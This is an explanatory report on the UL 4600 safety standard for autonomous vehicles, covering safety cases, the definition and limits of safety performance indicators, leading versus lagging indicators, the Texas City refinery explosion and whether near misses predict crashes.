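# Safety performance indicators and field feedback in UL 4600, and their use for general-purpose AI

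## What UL 4600 is and why a safety case needs data from the road

UL 4600 is a voluntary safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories, an American non-profit that writes safety standards, published the first edition in April 2020 as the *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*. The standard uses driverless road vehicles as its main example, though its publisher also offers it for mining machines, farm machines and small unmanned aircraft. UL 4600 requires the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Many other product standards instead list tests that a product must pass. The developer must also keep the safety case valid for as long as the vehicle is in service. To support this, the standard requires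 safety performance indicators, which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes as a means of monitoring the safety case and acting when a violation appears.

### A small safety case

Take a driverless car that must yield to pedestrians at crossings. Every safety case applies to a stated operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which the developer intends the vehicle to drive itself. Suppose that this car's ODD is city streets with a limit of 40 km/h, by day and night, without snow. A very small safety case for it, with invented figures, could look like this:

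- Top claim: within its ODD, the car yields to pedestrians at crossings, with an acceptably low risk of hitting one.
- Sub-claim 1: the car detects people who are about to cross early enough to stop for them.
- Sub-claim 2: once the car has detected someone, it stops short of the crossing.
- Assumption: people enter crossings at no more than 3 metres per second, a gentle run.
- Evidence: for sub-claim 1, the share of pedestrians that the car's software missed in recordings from those streets; for sub-claim 2, braking trials on a closed track and in simulation.

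A claim is a statement that must be true for the argument to hold, so if either sub-claim fails, the top claim loses its support. The top claim depends just as much on the assumption. With half a second to react and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 2.7 seconds and 18 metres to stop from 40 km/h. A runner at 3 metres per second covers about 8 metres in that time, so the developer has to show that the car notices people up to 8 metres to the side of its path. An electric scooter at 6 metres per second covers about 16 metres. If scooter riders start using the crossings, the recordings and braking trials are still valid, but the top claim no longer follows from them.

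The developer of a driverless car also needs to argue that the car will respond safely if it leaves its ODD, a claim that a conventional car would not need. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that safety engineers have often relied on a human operator to keep a machine within its limits, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather. A car with no driver has to do this itself, and it may still end up outside its ODD, for example if the ODD excludes snow and snow starts to fall halfway through a trip.

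### Who wrote the standard, and how it has changed

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the first recorded traffic death involving an autonomous vehicle. A month later Mike Wagner, chief executive of the safety company Edge Case Research, spoke about the state of the industry at an Underwriters Laboratories event. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces UL 4600 to conversations Wagner then had with Deborah Prince, who managed the laboratories' standards programme. Philip Koopman, chief technology officer of Edge Case Research and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, led the technical work. A panel of 31 experts received hundreds of comments and then voted on the text. Its members came from developers such as Aurora and Uber, and from an insurer, a consumer group and the US Department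 of Transportation.

The second edition appeared on 15 March 2022. Its largest change concerned the person who checks the safety case. Under the first edition, according to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), the independent assessor mainly audited whether the safety case was complete and traceable, and left the technical judgement to the development team's own self-assessment. Koopman, author of *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022), reported that the new edition gave the assessor the technical substance to examine as well as the form. The third edition followed on 17 March 2023 and added examples specific to trucks, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) sets out. (UL Standards & Engagement is the name under which the publisher now issues its standards.)

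The third edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) seems to be the latest. The web store of the American National Standards Institute still listed it as the most recent in mid-2026. In 2020 the publisher expected to update the standard about once a year, but updates have been slower than that.

### Scope, prompts and the missing pass mark

UL 4600 covers more than the vehicle. It uses the word "item" for everything the safety case has to include, because a driverless car may also depend on infrastructure, outside services and support processes. The standard does not cover anything a human driver does, including how well a person supervises the system or takes back control. It requires a plan for information security, but little else on that subject.

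Each clause states a requirement, followed by a list of "prompt elements", which are topics for the developer to consider. The standard grades these as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. One highly recommended prompt is to add up the total risk of the item instead of judging each hazard alone. The voting draft of the first edition contained a claim that the vehicle senses its surroundings acceptably well. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that the developer had to support this claim with at least two figures, the rate of missed objects and the rate of "ghost" objects that were not there, and could add other measures. The rate of missed objects is the evidence for sub-claim 1 in the small safety case above.

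The standard also lists pitfalls, and a good part of its length (281 pages in the first edition) covers things that a design team might overlook, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle or a black tyre tread lying on fresh black asphalt. Koopman has called it a list of "Did you think of that?" questions, and a developer need only address those that matter for its vehicle. According to the standard's scope statement, its requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add items of their own.

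UL states that UL 4600 defines no pass/fail criteria for safety, sets no acceptable level of risk and does not decide when releasing a product is ethical. Koopman told Mobility Engineering in 2020 that the standard applies to the safety case rather than the product. As Koopman and Widen summarise the definitions, a vehicle is "safe" when its remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it, and "acceptable" means sufficient to reach the overall risk that the safety case determines. The developer therefore chooses the target and then argues that the vehicle meets it.

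UL 4600 does not prescribe a fixed test because in 2020 the industry had not settled on a set of sensors or a way of testing, so such a test would have favoured one design or gone out of date. But this freedom means that two developers can both conform to UL 4600 while accepting quite different rates of injury, and an outsider may have no way of telling. The assessor can be an employee of the company who is independent of the project, and the company has no duty to publish the safety case or even to announce that it conforms. Many companies treat the standard as guidance and never seek a formal finding of conformance. UL Standards & Engagement notes that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, both refer to the standard in their accounts of their safety cases.

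### Why testing before release falls short

If a developer picks its own target, the evidence that the vehicle meets that target has to carry a lot of weight. The most direct evidence would be a long record of driving without a death. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, worked out how long that record would have to be. They took as their benchmark the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If *F* is the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, then the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than the benchmark, *n* must be large enough that a car exactly as bad as the benchmark would get through cleanly only 5% of the time:

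$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death along the way would lengthen the test. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, showing it with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same hundred cars.

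At the time of these figures, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. A fleet of 3,000 cars on the same schedule would pass 275 million miles in about five months. But a developer is unlikely to run thousands of cars before putting them into service, so most of this evidence comes after the decision to deploy, which it was meant to support.

Deaths are the hardest outcome to test for because they are much rarer than reported crashes as a whole. Kalra and Paddock's lower bound is 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, or 3.9 million without a reported injury, so testing can provide some evidence about ordinary crashes before release. Kalra and Paddock suggest adding simulation, mathematical modelling and scenario testing, but they conclude that uncertainty will remain when the cars reach the public.

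Software updates make the problem worse. Kalra and Paddock observe that statistically verifying a change in performance takes many millions of miles each time. Their hypothetical fleet of a hundred cars covers about 1.8 million miles a month. If its developer issued new software every month, the fleet would drive just enough miles on each version to meet the lower bound for crashes, and only if that version had none. A developer can reply that most of the software stays the same between versions and that most of the old evidence still applies. That is often reasonable, but it is a further claim that also needs evidence.

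Test driving also does little to uncover rare events that nobody thought to list. A kind of event that happens once in ten million miles has roughly a one in ten chance of occurring in a million miles of testing, but a fleet that later drives a hundred million miles will encounter it about ten times. Simulation does not solve this problem, because engineers mostly simulate events they have already thought of.

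Koopman and Widen collect cases from public roads. One robotaxi followed an articulated bus, tracked only its front half and drove into the back. Another drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. The most serious case began when another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but also struck her. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of her, and then pulled over with her underneath.

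The small safety case above would not have covered this event. Its sub-claims concern detecting people who are about to cross and stopping before reaching them, not a person already lying under the car. The company presented the event as an unforeseeable freak accident. Koopman and Widen disagree, arguing that a vehicle that has just hit someone should not move until it has established where that person is. Their objection is fair. An event can be quite foreseeable in hindsight and still be missing from the safety case on the day of release, which limits how much assurance a list of sub-claims can give.

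The environment changes too, as the scooter example showed. Cities repaint junctions, new kinds of vehicle appear, and people may learn to behave differently around driverless cars. The benchmark of human driving also changes. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that only matched human drivers in 1994 would have been well behind them by 2013.

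### From safe for life to defects expected in service

Car makers, by contrast, have traditionally presumed that a vehicle is safe once it enters series production. According to Koopman and Widen, the industry treats any safety defect found later as the result of faulty development or manufacturing, to be fixed by a recall. Government approval does not ensure safety either. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) note that the federal vehicle safety standards do not address automated driving, so a driverless car could comply with all of them and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall".

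Koopman's *SEAMS Keynote talk* (2022) calls the idea that a vehicle is safe for its whole life a "useful fiction". In his account, the idea also did harm by giving companies a motive to deny or play down evidence of defects, since admitting one meant blame and an expensive recall. He proposes that developers expect defects to appear in service and look for them. Vehicles would report incidents automatically, and engineers would respond every day as ordinary work, ideally before anyone was hurt. In notes from the same year, Koopman describes older safety cases as deductive arguments that assume complete knowledge of the requirements and the environment. He wants inductive safety cases, which allow for risks that nobody has yet identified and attach measurements to their claims so that warning signs show up early.

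Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, so he is not a neutral source on it. His position also raises the worry that a company that expects to find defects after release may release too early and let the public find them. UL 4600 guards against this only partly. It demands a full safety case, with evidence from the design process onwards, that also covers defects still unknown. But it does not settle how much may remain unknown at release, because that depends on the acceptable risk that the developer sets for itself. Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic and the incidents on the street still justify monitoring vehicles in service, independently of Koopman's view, and regulators have begun to act on this. The first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which a UN agency announced in June 2026, require continuous monitoring (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars,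 says UN*, 2026).

The rest of this report explains what safety performance indicators measure, when a bad reading counts against a claim, and what the developer must then do. It also considers whether the same method could serve for general-purpose AI, meaning models and products that can do many kinds of task their developers did not fix in advance. Nobody has yet specified operating conditions for such AI as definite as a 40 km/h street without snow.

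## What counts as a safety performance indicator

The first edition of UL 4600 defined a safety performance indicator (SPI) broadly, as a performance metric that relates specifically to safety. This covers both the number of collisions and the number of pedestrians that a single sensor fails to detect. Fratrik and Nneji (2020) presented the new standard to a partnership on mine automation and explained SPIs through three questions: whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether the field data look as the developer expected.

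These questions are a fair guide to what is worth measuring, but they don't settle whether a particular metric is an indicator. Developers also track key performance indicators, which measure how well a product works or how a project is progressing, and many of these are loosely related to safety. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, noticed a tendency to call such measures SPIs and proposed a stricter test. They define an indicator as "a metric supported by evidence" and add that the metric "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". Ratiu and colleagues quote the same definition from the 2023 edition, so the proposal seems to have entered the standard.

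### The parts of the definition

In the small safety case for a car that yields to pedestrians, the first sub-claim was that the car detects people early enough to stop for them, which takes 18 metres from 40 km/h. An indicator for this sub-claim, again with invented figures, could be that, of the last 100,000 pedestrians who crossed in front of the fleet, the cars first detected no more than 10 from less than 18 metres away.

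The metric is the number of late detections. Metrics can also describe design quality or how closely people follow procedures. Koopman and Kane's examples include incidents per million kilometres, maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs and significant defects per thousand lines of code, so a developer can have indicators before the vehicle has carried anyone. Koopman (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021*, adds the rate at which a car enters a buffer zone around pedestrians, the time it spends too close to the vehicle ahead, and the rate at which several sensors fail together. Each metric needs a careful definition. For example, if a child runs out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, no car could have detected her at 18 metres, and the developer has to decide whether to count this as a late detection.

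In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), Denney and Pai, who work on aviation safety at NASA's Ames Research Center, treat exposure as a separate part of every indicator. Exposure is the amount of operation over which events are counted, here 100,000 pedestrians. It matters because ten late detections would be a good result over 100,000 pedestrians but a terrible one over 100. Koopman and Kane's definition does not mention exposure, but many of their examples are rates, which include it.

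"Supported by evidence" means that the value is measured. An engineer's calculation that a car's two computers will fail together once in a century is a prediction, and only a record of actual failures can show that it is wrong. To measure late detections, the developer could review road recordings, where later frames often show that someone was standing at the kerb before the car detected them.

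Comparing the metric with the threshold, here 10, gives a result of true or false. The threshold can be far more complicated than a single number, such as a safe region for the car's speed, position and distance from others taken together. Since UL 4600 sets no pass mark, the developer chooses the threshold as well.

To "condition" a claim is to make its acceptance depend on the comparison. While the count is 10 or below, the indicator supports the sub-claim. An eleventh late detection is a violation, and the developer must then treat the sub-claim as false. An indicator that uses running data can be true for years before a violation occurs.

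Finally, the claim has to be in the safety case. Denney and Pai are more liberal and let an indicator attach to an assumption, a requirement, a piece of evidence or a safeguard. This would help with the crossing, where tracking the share of people entering faster than the assumed 3 metres per second would have revealed the electric scooters. Under Koopman and Kane's wording, the developer would first have to restate the assumption as a claim, which is a small step and probably a good habit.

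### What UL 4600 requires

Chapter 16 of the standard deals entirely with metrics and indicators, and prompts in four other chapters refer to them. The table follows the overview by Ratiu and colleagues.

| Provision | What it asks of the developer |
|---|---|
| Clause 16.1.1 | Include indicators in the safety case |
| Clauses 16.2.1 to 16.2.5 | Define the indicators |
| Clause 16.3.1 | Collect violations and metric data |
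| Clause 16.3.2 | Improve the item on the basis of the indicator data |
| Clause 16.3.3 | Use other data to test and improve how well the indicators predict |
| Prompt 5.4.3.2 (required) | Use indicators where evidence concerns matters that are difficult to reproduce |
| Prompt 5.6.1.3 (highly recommended) | Use metrics to evaluate the safety culture |
| Prompt 6.5.1.3 (highly recommended) | Estimate the remaining risk from leading metrics, and recalibrate them against lagging ones |
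| Note 9.1.4.6.3 (mandatory) | Link indicator data to the configuration item, such as a software version, that they describe |
| Prompt 14.6.2.2 (required) | Consider, when assessing a software update, whether the indicators need updating too |

Lagging indicators count harm already done, and leading indicators count earlier signs of trouble. A note in chapter 16 says a developer may not rely on lagging indicators alone.

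An indicator can easily mislead without the provisions in chapters 9 and 14. Suppose that a developer issues new software every month and that the fleet meets 100,000 pedestrians on each version. Eleven versions produce 4 late detections each and the twelfth produces 40. If the developer pools the year's data, the average is 7 per version, which is below the threshold of 10 and hides the fact that the twelfth version exceeded it.

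A software update can also make a threshold outdated. If new software allows the car to drive at 50 km/h, it needs about 26 metres to stop instead of 18. An indicator that still counts detections as late only below 18 metres could stay within its limit while the car regularly detects people too late to stop. The developer therefore has to review the indicators along with the software.

Clause 16.3.3 gives the developer a reason to keep collecting measures that do not meet the strict definition of an indicator. For example, if a measure of sloppy steering turns out to rise shortly before crashes, the developer may want to write a claim about it and set a threshold.

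### Similar measures with other purposes

In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) use "performance indicator" for any measurable quantity that characterises how well a system or one of its parts performs. They reserve "safety performance indicator" (SPI) for a quantity that belongs to a safety argument. The same number can therefore be an SPI in one safety case and an ordinary performance measure in another, depending on whether it is linked to a claim.

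An on-board safety monitor, unlike a safety performance indicator, has to make one vehicle act in time. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, the abstract of a 2017 keynote, Koopman proposed surrounding the driving software with "safety envelopes". The vehicle drives itself freely inside a safe envelope, but must carry out a failsafe action, such as a controlled stop, inside an unsafe one. Some violations of an indicator may also trigger a shutdown, but others become visible only when engineers look back over data from the whole fleet.

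Denney and Pai similarly distinguish assessing risk during a mission, such as a single taxi operation, from revising the risk assessment between missions. The two activities can share data. For example, a developer can count how often the on-board monitor stops the cars, compare the rate with a threshold, and attach the result to the claim that the driving software rarely needs the monitor to intervene. The activation rate is then an indicator, although the monitor itself is still not one. Schubert and colleagues combine the two activities more closely, proposing that vehicles use performance indicators, including those from a safety argument, to assess their own abilities and adapt while driving.

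Aviation used the term "safety performance indicator" long before UL 4600 did. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets rules on safety management in Annex 19 to its founding convention. Until 26 November 2026, these rules defined an indicator as a "data-based parameter used for monitoring and assessing safety performance". ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026) now defines it as a metric for measuring and monitoring the safety performance of a state or a service provider, including progress towards a safety objective.

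Both aviation definitions concern the performance of an organisation or a country, and neither mentions an argument or a threshold. Aviation has a separate term, the safety performance target, for the value that an indicator is meant to reach over a given period, and under the amended rules, states are to set targets only "where appropriate". The amendment also dropped a requirement that each state establish an acceptable level of safety performance. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) explains that states had found this difficult.

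Koopman and Kane call their definition a superset of the aviation use because it adds technical and design metrics to operational ones. It does cover more kinds of quantity, but it is narrower in another respect. An airline can use a count of hard landings as an indicator with no target or claim attached, but that count would not qualify under UL 4600.

### What a violation proves

When a developer attaches an indicator to a claim, it commits itself to a conditional statement. If *C* is the claim, *M* the metric and *T* the highest value that the threshold allows, the statement is

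$$C \Rightarrow M \le T$$

*C* is false if *M* exceeds *T*, but it may still be false if *M* stays at or below *T*, because something else may have kept the metric low. Ratiu and colleagues describe an indicator as an under-specified estimate of the claim's negation, meaning that it detects some of the ways the claim can fail and misses others.

The indicator for late detections misses several problems. It records when the car first detected someone, so it misses cases where the car detects a pedestrian at 30 metres and loses track of her at 20. It measures distance along the road, so it may miss a scooter that approaches fast from the side. If the software that reviews the recordings has the same trouble with dark clothing as the car's software, both will miss the person and the count will be too low. If the developer excludes people who emerge from behind parked vans, the indicator cannot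 show that the car passes parked vans too fast.

How much a satisfied indicator should reassure anyone depends on how many of these failures it would have caught. Suppose that engineers start with a 10% suspicion that the sub-claim is false. Suppose also that the indicator would show a violation in 60% of the cases where the sub-claim is false, and never where it is true. After a satisfactory reading, the chance that the sub-claim is false is

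$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90} \approx 4\%$$

If an indicator would catch only 10% of the failures, the same calculation gives about 9%, which is hardly better than having no measurement. Developers seldom know these percentages, but the calculation shows why many satisfied indicators can be strong or weak evidence of safety, depending on the share of failures they would catch.

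A violation is stronger evidence, but not conclusive. The recordings may contain errors, a rare event may have happened by chance, or the developer may have chosen a stricter threshold than the claim needed. Koopman and Kane still treat the claim as falsified, and this seems the right default. A badly chosen threshold is itself a mistake in the safety case, so someone has to investigate either way.

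A false sub-claim also does not make the top claim false. Ratiu and colleagues note that violations low down in a safety case may happen more often and are less severe, because safety mechanisms and margins keep a local shortfall from turning into a loss. Denney and Pai give an example, with illustrative figures, of an aircraft that taxis by itself along a wet runway at dusk, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. One safeguard disengages the network when the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. This safeguard failed in 8 of 32 flight tests, from which they derive an indicator of no more than 2 failures in 10 taxi operations. The operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts, to make better use of the runway, and 4 of the next 10 operations count as failures.

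That is a clear violation, but it raises the estimated chance of running off the side of the runway only from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, which is still in the "low" risk category. The estimate exceeds the approved level of risk only if the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, which raises it to about 24 in 100,000. This can happen before any aircraft has left a runway. The first violation was a warning that the argument had lost some of its margin, and a developer who looked only at the top claim would have missed it.

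The example also depends on keeping the original definition of failure after the operator has relaxed the safeguard, as Denney and Pai insist. If the operator had redefined failure to match the new practice, the count might have excluded some of the four failures, and the indicator might have stayed satisfied.

### Five hard cases

Koopman and Kane use the smoothness of a taxi's cornering as an example of a key performance indicator, since passengers care about it but it may have little to do with crashes. It is not a safety performance indicator in an ordinary safety case, which makes no claim about smoothness. Poor control might cause both rough cornering and crashes, but even with that correlation, a drop in smoothness would show only that the ride had got worse, not that a claim in the safety case was false. Ride smoothness can be a safety performance indicator for other vehicles. Koopman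 lists a 2020 incident in Ohio in which a low-speed shuttle made an emergency stop on a false alarm and injured a passenger. If a shuttle's safety case claims that its braking will not throw people from their seats, then the rate of harsh stops, with a threshold, is an indicator, and a rate above the threshold would show that the claim is false.

A camera's miss rate is a metric, but it is not an indicator on its own. If the camera misses 1% of pedestrians, whether that is good enough depends on the rest of the car. Suppose the car also has a laser scanner that misses 1%, and the car fails to detect a person only if both sensors do. If the two sensors fail independently, the car misses 1 person in 10,000. If the scanner also misses half of the people the camera misses, the car misses 1 in 200. The miss rate that the standard's voting draft called for as evidence becomes an indicator when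 the developer makes a claim about it, for example that the camera misses no more than 1% of pedestrians within 30 metres. A violation would then show that the camera is worse than claimed in the safety case, but would not by itself show that the car fails to detect people.

Measuring this rate on the road is difficult because a car cannot count the people it fails to detect. For the example of a pedestrian at a crosswalk, Schubert and colleagues suggest proxies that the car can measure while driving. One is the uncertainty of the perception software, which engineers can estimate from the disagreement between several trained models. Others are weather, time of day and the car's speed, all of which affect how well it detects people. Setting a threshold on such a proxy also assumes that the proxy rises when the camera misses more people. If it does not, a violation may be a false alarm, and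 the absence of a violation is even weaker evidence of safety than usual.

The third case is a single crash of a particular type, where the safety case sets a budget of one such crash per 100 million kilometres. The crash rate across the fleet is an indicator, since it has a metric, a threshold and a claim. The crash itself is only one event in that indicator's data. Koopman and Kane point out that it may be the one crash the budget allowed, or part of a trend of too many, and that only the fleet's history can help decide which. The arithmetic is in a later section. If the safety case instead claimed that this type of crash never happens, one crash would refute it. The crash may also violate another indicator, for instance if the car's brakes responded more slowly than a lower claim allows. The developer should investigate the crash whether or not the budget has run out.

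Safety culture is less suited to such indicators. UL 4600 recommends metrics for it, and the definition by Koopman and Kane allows metrics of process quality. A company could satisfy every part of that definition by claiming that its managers act on safety concerns, with a threshold of at least 90% of reported concerns answered within 30 days. But it could miss the threshold either because managers stopped caring or because staff began to trust them and sent in more reports than they could handle. Meeting the threshold is also weak evidence of a good safety culture, because employees who expect no help may stop reporting concerns. Denney and Pai say that indicators represent the objectively quantifiable content of a safety argument, and much of what people mean by safety culture cannot be objectively quantified. The amended aviation rules ask states to support their indicators with "qualitative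 means as needed", which seems sensible here too.

Lastly, a hazard that no claim mentions cannot have an indicator of its own. Koopman and Kane accept this, writing that in the context of UL 4600, anything that is not in the safety case does not relate to safety. This is a useful rule for writing safety cases because it forces developers to write down whatever worries them, but it is false as a description of the world. The robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it was dangerous whether or not any claim covered people under the car.

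This gap would remain even if every listed claim had indicators, which is unlikely. Ratiu and colleagues consider a safety case too large for developers to attach indicators to every claim. Broad claims near the top of the safety case give some protection. If one of them limits how often the car seriously injures anyone, injuries from a hazard that nobody foresaw count towards that limit, though only after people have been hurt. A developer can also make a claim about what the hazard list misses, for example that the cars meet an unlisted type of event no more than once per million kilometres. Exceeding that rate would show that the list is less complete than the safety case assumes, but would not identify which other hazards are missing.

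## Leading and lagging indicators, and whether early signs predict crashes

A leading indicator, such as a count of near misses, is meant to warn the developer before anyone gets hurt, unlike a lagging indicator such as a count of injuries. This works only if the leading indicator predicts the harm, a property called predictive validity. INGAA, an association of American gas pipeline companies, describes this in its guidance on leading indicators as the extent to which a score predicts some criterion measure. For a driverless fleet, the score could be near misses per million kilometres and the criterion injuries over the same distance.

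### The same event can be leading or lagging

Suppose a driverless car bumps into a parked van at walking pace. A count of such bumps is a lagging indicator for a claim about property damage, because the bump is itself the harm. The same count is a leading indicator for a claim about deaths, because nobody has died but a car that hits vans may later hit a person. The developer can use the count for both claims, with a different threshold for each.

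Organisations often call metrics leading or lagging without naming the harm, and then disagree about which are which. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, lists near misses as lagging metrics, alongside injury reports. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), from a chemical industry body, has four tiers of metrics, from serious incidents at the top to how well everyday safeguards work at the bottom. Near misses fall in the lower two tiers, where the guide draws no firm line between leading and lagging.

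The same disagreement exists for driverless cars. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report by the research company TRL for the UK government, Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022) treat disengagements, in which the car hands control back to a person, as leading indicators. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) gives how often human drivers intervene as an example of a lagging indicator. Both classifications are reasonable, because an intervention shows that the system has already failed at something, but usually nobody has been hurt.

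*Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) found similar confusion in two influential documents on process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants. Under the formal definition in one of them, a guide from the British safety regulator, an alarm that fails during a routine test counts towards a leading indicator. But the guide also lists the number of alarms that fail "either in use or during testing" as an example of a lagging indicator.

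Hopkins, a sociologist, concluded that it matters little whether an indicator is called leading or lagging. He would ask whether it measures how well the safeguards are working, and whether the events it counts happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. If the undesired events themselves are frequent enough, a company should count those, and it should go back to earlier precursors only as far as it needs to. Which events are frequent enough depends on scale. A regulator can track deaths across a whole industry, but a single site may go years without one and has to track injuries or leaks instead. Similarly, a robotaxi company might track minor collisions across its fleet but need near misses to compare two neighbourhoods.

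### Texas City and the wrong kind of indicator

The other document was the report of the Baker panel, which reviewed BP's American refineries after an explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in March 2005. The panel found that BP had relied on lagging indicators of process safety rather than leading ones, and that this had made it harder for the company to detect worsening conditions.

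Hopkins disagreed with this diagnosis. BP had relied on measures such as injuries that kept people away from work. These mostly reflect falls, trips and vehicle accidents, and a refinery can have few of those while its pipes and vessels are in a dangerous state. In his view, BP's figures measured the wrong hazard, and it did not matter that they were lagging. The panel itself recommended a lagging indicator, a combined count of fires, explosions, hazardous releases and process-related injuries.

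The record at Texas City supports Hopkins. Before the explosion, the site's recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average, and in 2004 it had improved so much that BP paid the whole workforce an extra bonus. Three people died at the site that year, two of them in process-related accidents, but the injury rate excluded deaths. Annual leaks and spills rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP collected these figures, but senior managers' performance contracts contained no measure of process safety.

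A company running a driverless fleet could make the same mistake. Very few reported scrapes in car parks would be weak evidence about whether its cars detect pedestrians at night, because scrapes and missed pedestrians have different causes. Relabelling the scrape count from a lagging to a leading indicator would not make it a better predictor of missed pedestrians.

Hopkins supported tying managers' pay to process safety, but he warned that people then have a reason to manage the indicator instead of the hazard. He was most wary of counts of safety activities. A manager can in good conscience increase the number of people trained by shortening the course, whereas understating a failure rate usually takes some dishonesty. The need for dishonesty is a weaker safeguard for driverless cars, because a developer can change the behaviour that the indicator counts. If managers want less hard braking,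 engineers can make the car brake more gently, even when it should brake hard.

### Recalibrating early signs against later harm

To see how a developer can recalibrate leading metrics against lagging ones, as UL 4600 recommends, return to the car that must yield at crossings, again with invented figures. The developer expects one injury for every 500 near misses with pedestrians, and its safety case accepts 0.1 injuries per million kilometres. It therefore sets a threshold of 50 near misses per million kilometres. Over the next year the fleet has 2,000 near misses, which should mean 4 injuries, but it injures 10 people. The ratio is now one injury for every 200 near misses. If the developer still accepts only 0.1 injuries per million kilometres, it has to lower the threshold from 50 near misses to 20. (Whether 10 injuries instead of 4 could be bad luck is a matter for the next section.)

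The developer could correct its ratio only because people had been injured. Before release, it has to base the ratio on human driving, simulation or engineers' judgement. A leading indicator is therefore least reliable early in deployment, when lagging data are also scarce.

Ratiu and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee in advance that a set of leading indicators will predict losses well enough, or early enough for the developer to respond. They propose "meta-SPIs", indicators that monitor the other indicators. One of them detects cases in which the fleet suffers a loss although no indicator lower down in the safety case was violated. For example, a car might injure a pedestrian while late detections, braking and every other measured quantity are within their limits, which would mean the leading indicators gave no warning.

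### Four premises behind leading indicators

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, give the main argument for leading indicators. A developer has to release its cars while it is still uncertain how safe they are, and it should not wait for several fatal crashes before it acts. If near misses are much more common than losses, then correcting their root causes can build confidence faster than losses occur. This argument rests on four premises:

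1. Precursors are much more common than crashes.
2. Precursors and crashes have the same causes.
3. The rate of precursors rises and falls with the risk of a crash.
4. Fixing the causes of precursors lowers that risk.

There is good evidence that precursors are common. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google Research and three universities, compared hard braking with police-reported crashes. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did, even though the braking data covered only recent driving and the crash data went back years. On local roads in California, drivers braked hard about 0.03 times per mile and crashed about 7.5 times per million miles, or roughly 4,000 hard-braking events per crash.

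However, the number depends heavily on the definition. According to Traffic Technology Today, there is no widely accepted definition of a near miss. *Evaluating harsh braking events as a surrogate measure*, a study of interstate highways in New Jersey, counts any deceleration above 6 feet per second squared as harsh. That is about 1.8 metres per second squared, little more than a third of the braking assumed for the car at the crossing. Such a low threshold captures many more events, but more of them will be ordinary driving.

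### Whether near misses and crashes have the same causes

Researchers have long used near-crashes recorded by cars fitted with cameras and sensors to study distraction, fatigue and teenage drivers, because even a large study of this kind records few crashes. According to Li and colleagues, Guo and colleagues proposed two conditions for using near-crashes in place of crashes in research on distraction. The two kinds of event should have a similar causal mechanism, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Testing the mechanism requires detailed crash investigation, so most researchers have tested the correlation instead. As a result, the claim that the mechanisms are similar is often supported by evidence of correlation.

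Hazardous industries have argued for decades about whether minor and major accidents share causes. The dispute goes back to Heinrich's accident triangle of 1931, which many people have read as implying that minor accidents are precursors of major ones. Bellamy and Sol (2012), in *A literature review on safety performance indicators*, written for the Dutch government, report that some specialists accept this idea and others question it. Critics doubt that small leaks and near misses have the same causes as major accidents, and they worry that frequent small events will draw attention away from rare catastrophes. Defenders reply that small events reveal weaknesses in how a company manages safety.

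Texas City gives some support to both sides. Trips and falls were a poor guide to the danger of an explosion, while leaks and spills were a better one because they involved the same hazard. A developer therefore has to show, for each precursor separately, how it could lead to the crash the claim is about.

Some crashes have no corresponding near misses. A car brakes hard when it detects a pedestrian late, but it does not brake at all if it never detects the pedestrian. A likely example is the robotaxi that tracked only the front half of an articulated bus and drove into the back. A count of hard braking might have given no warning of that crash, because the software did not register a need to brake.

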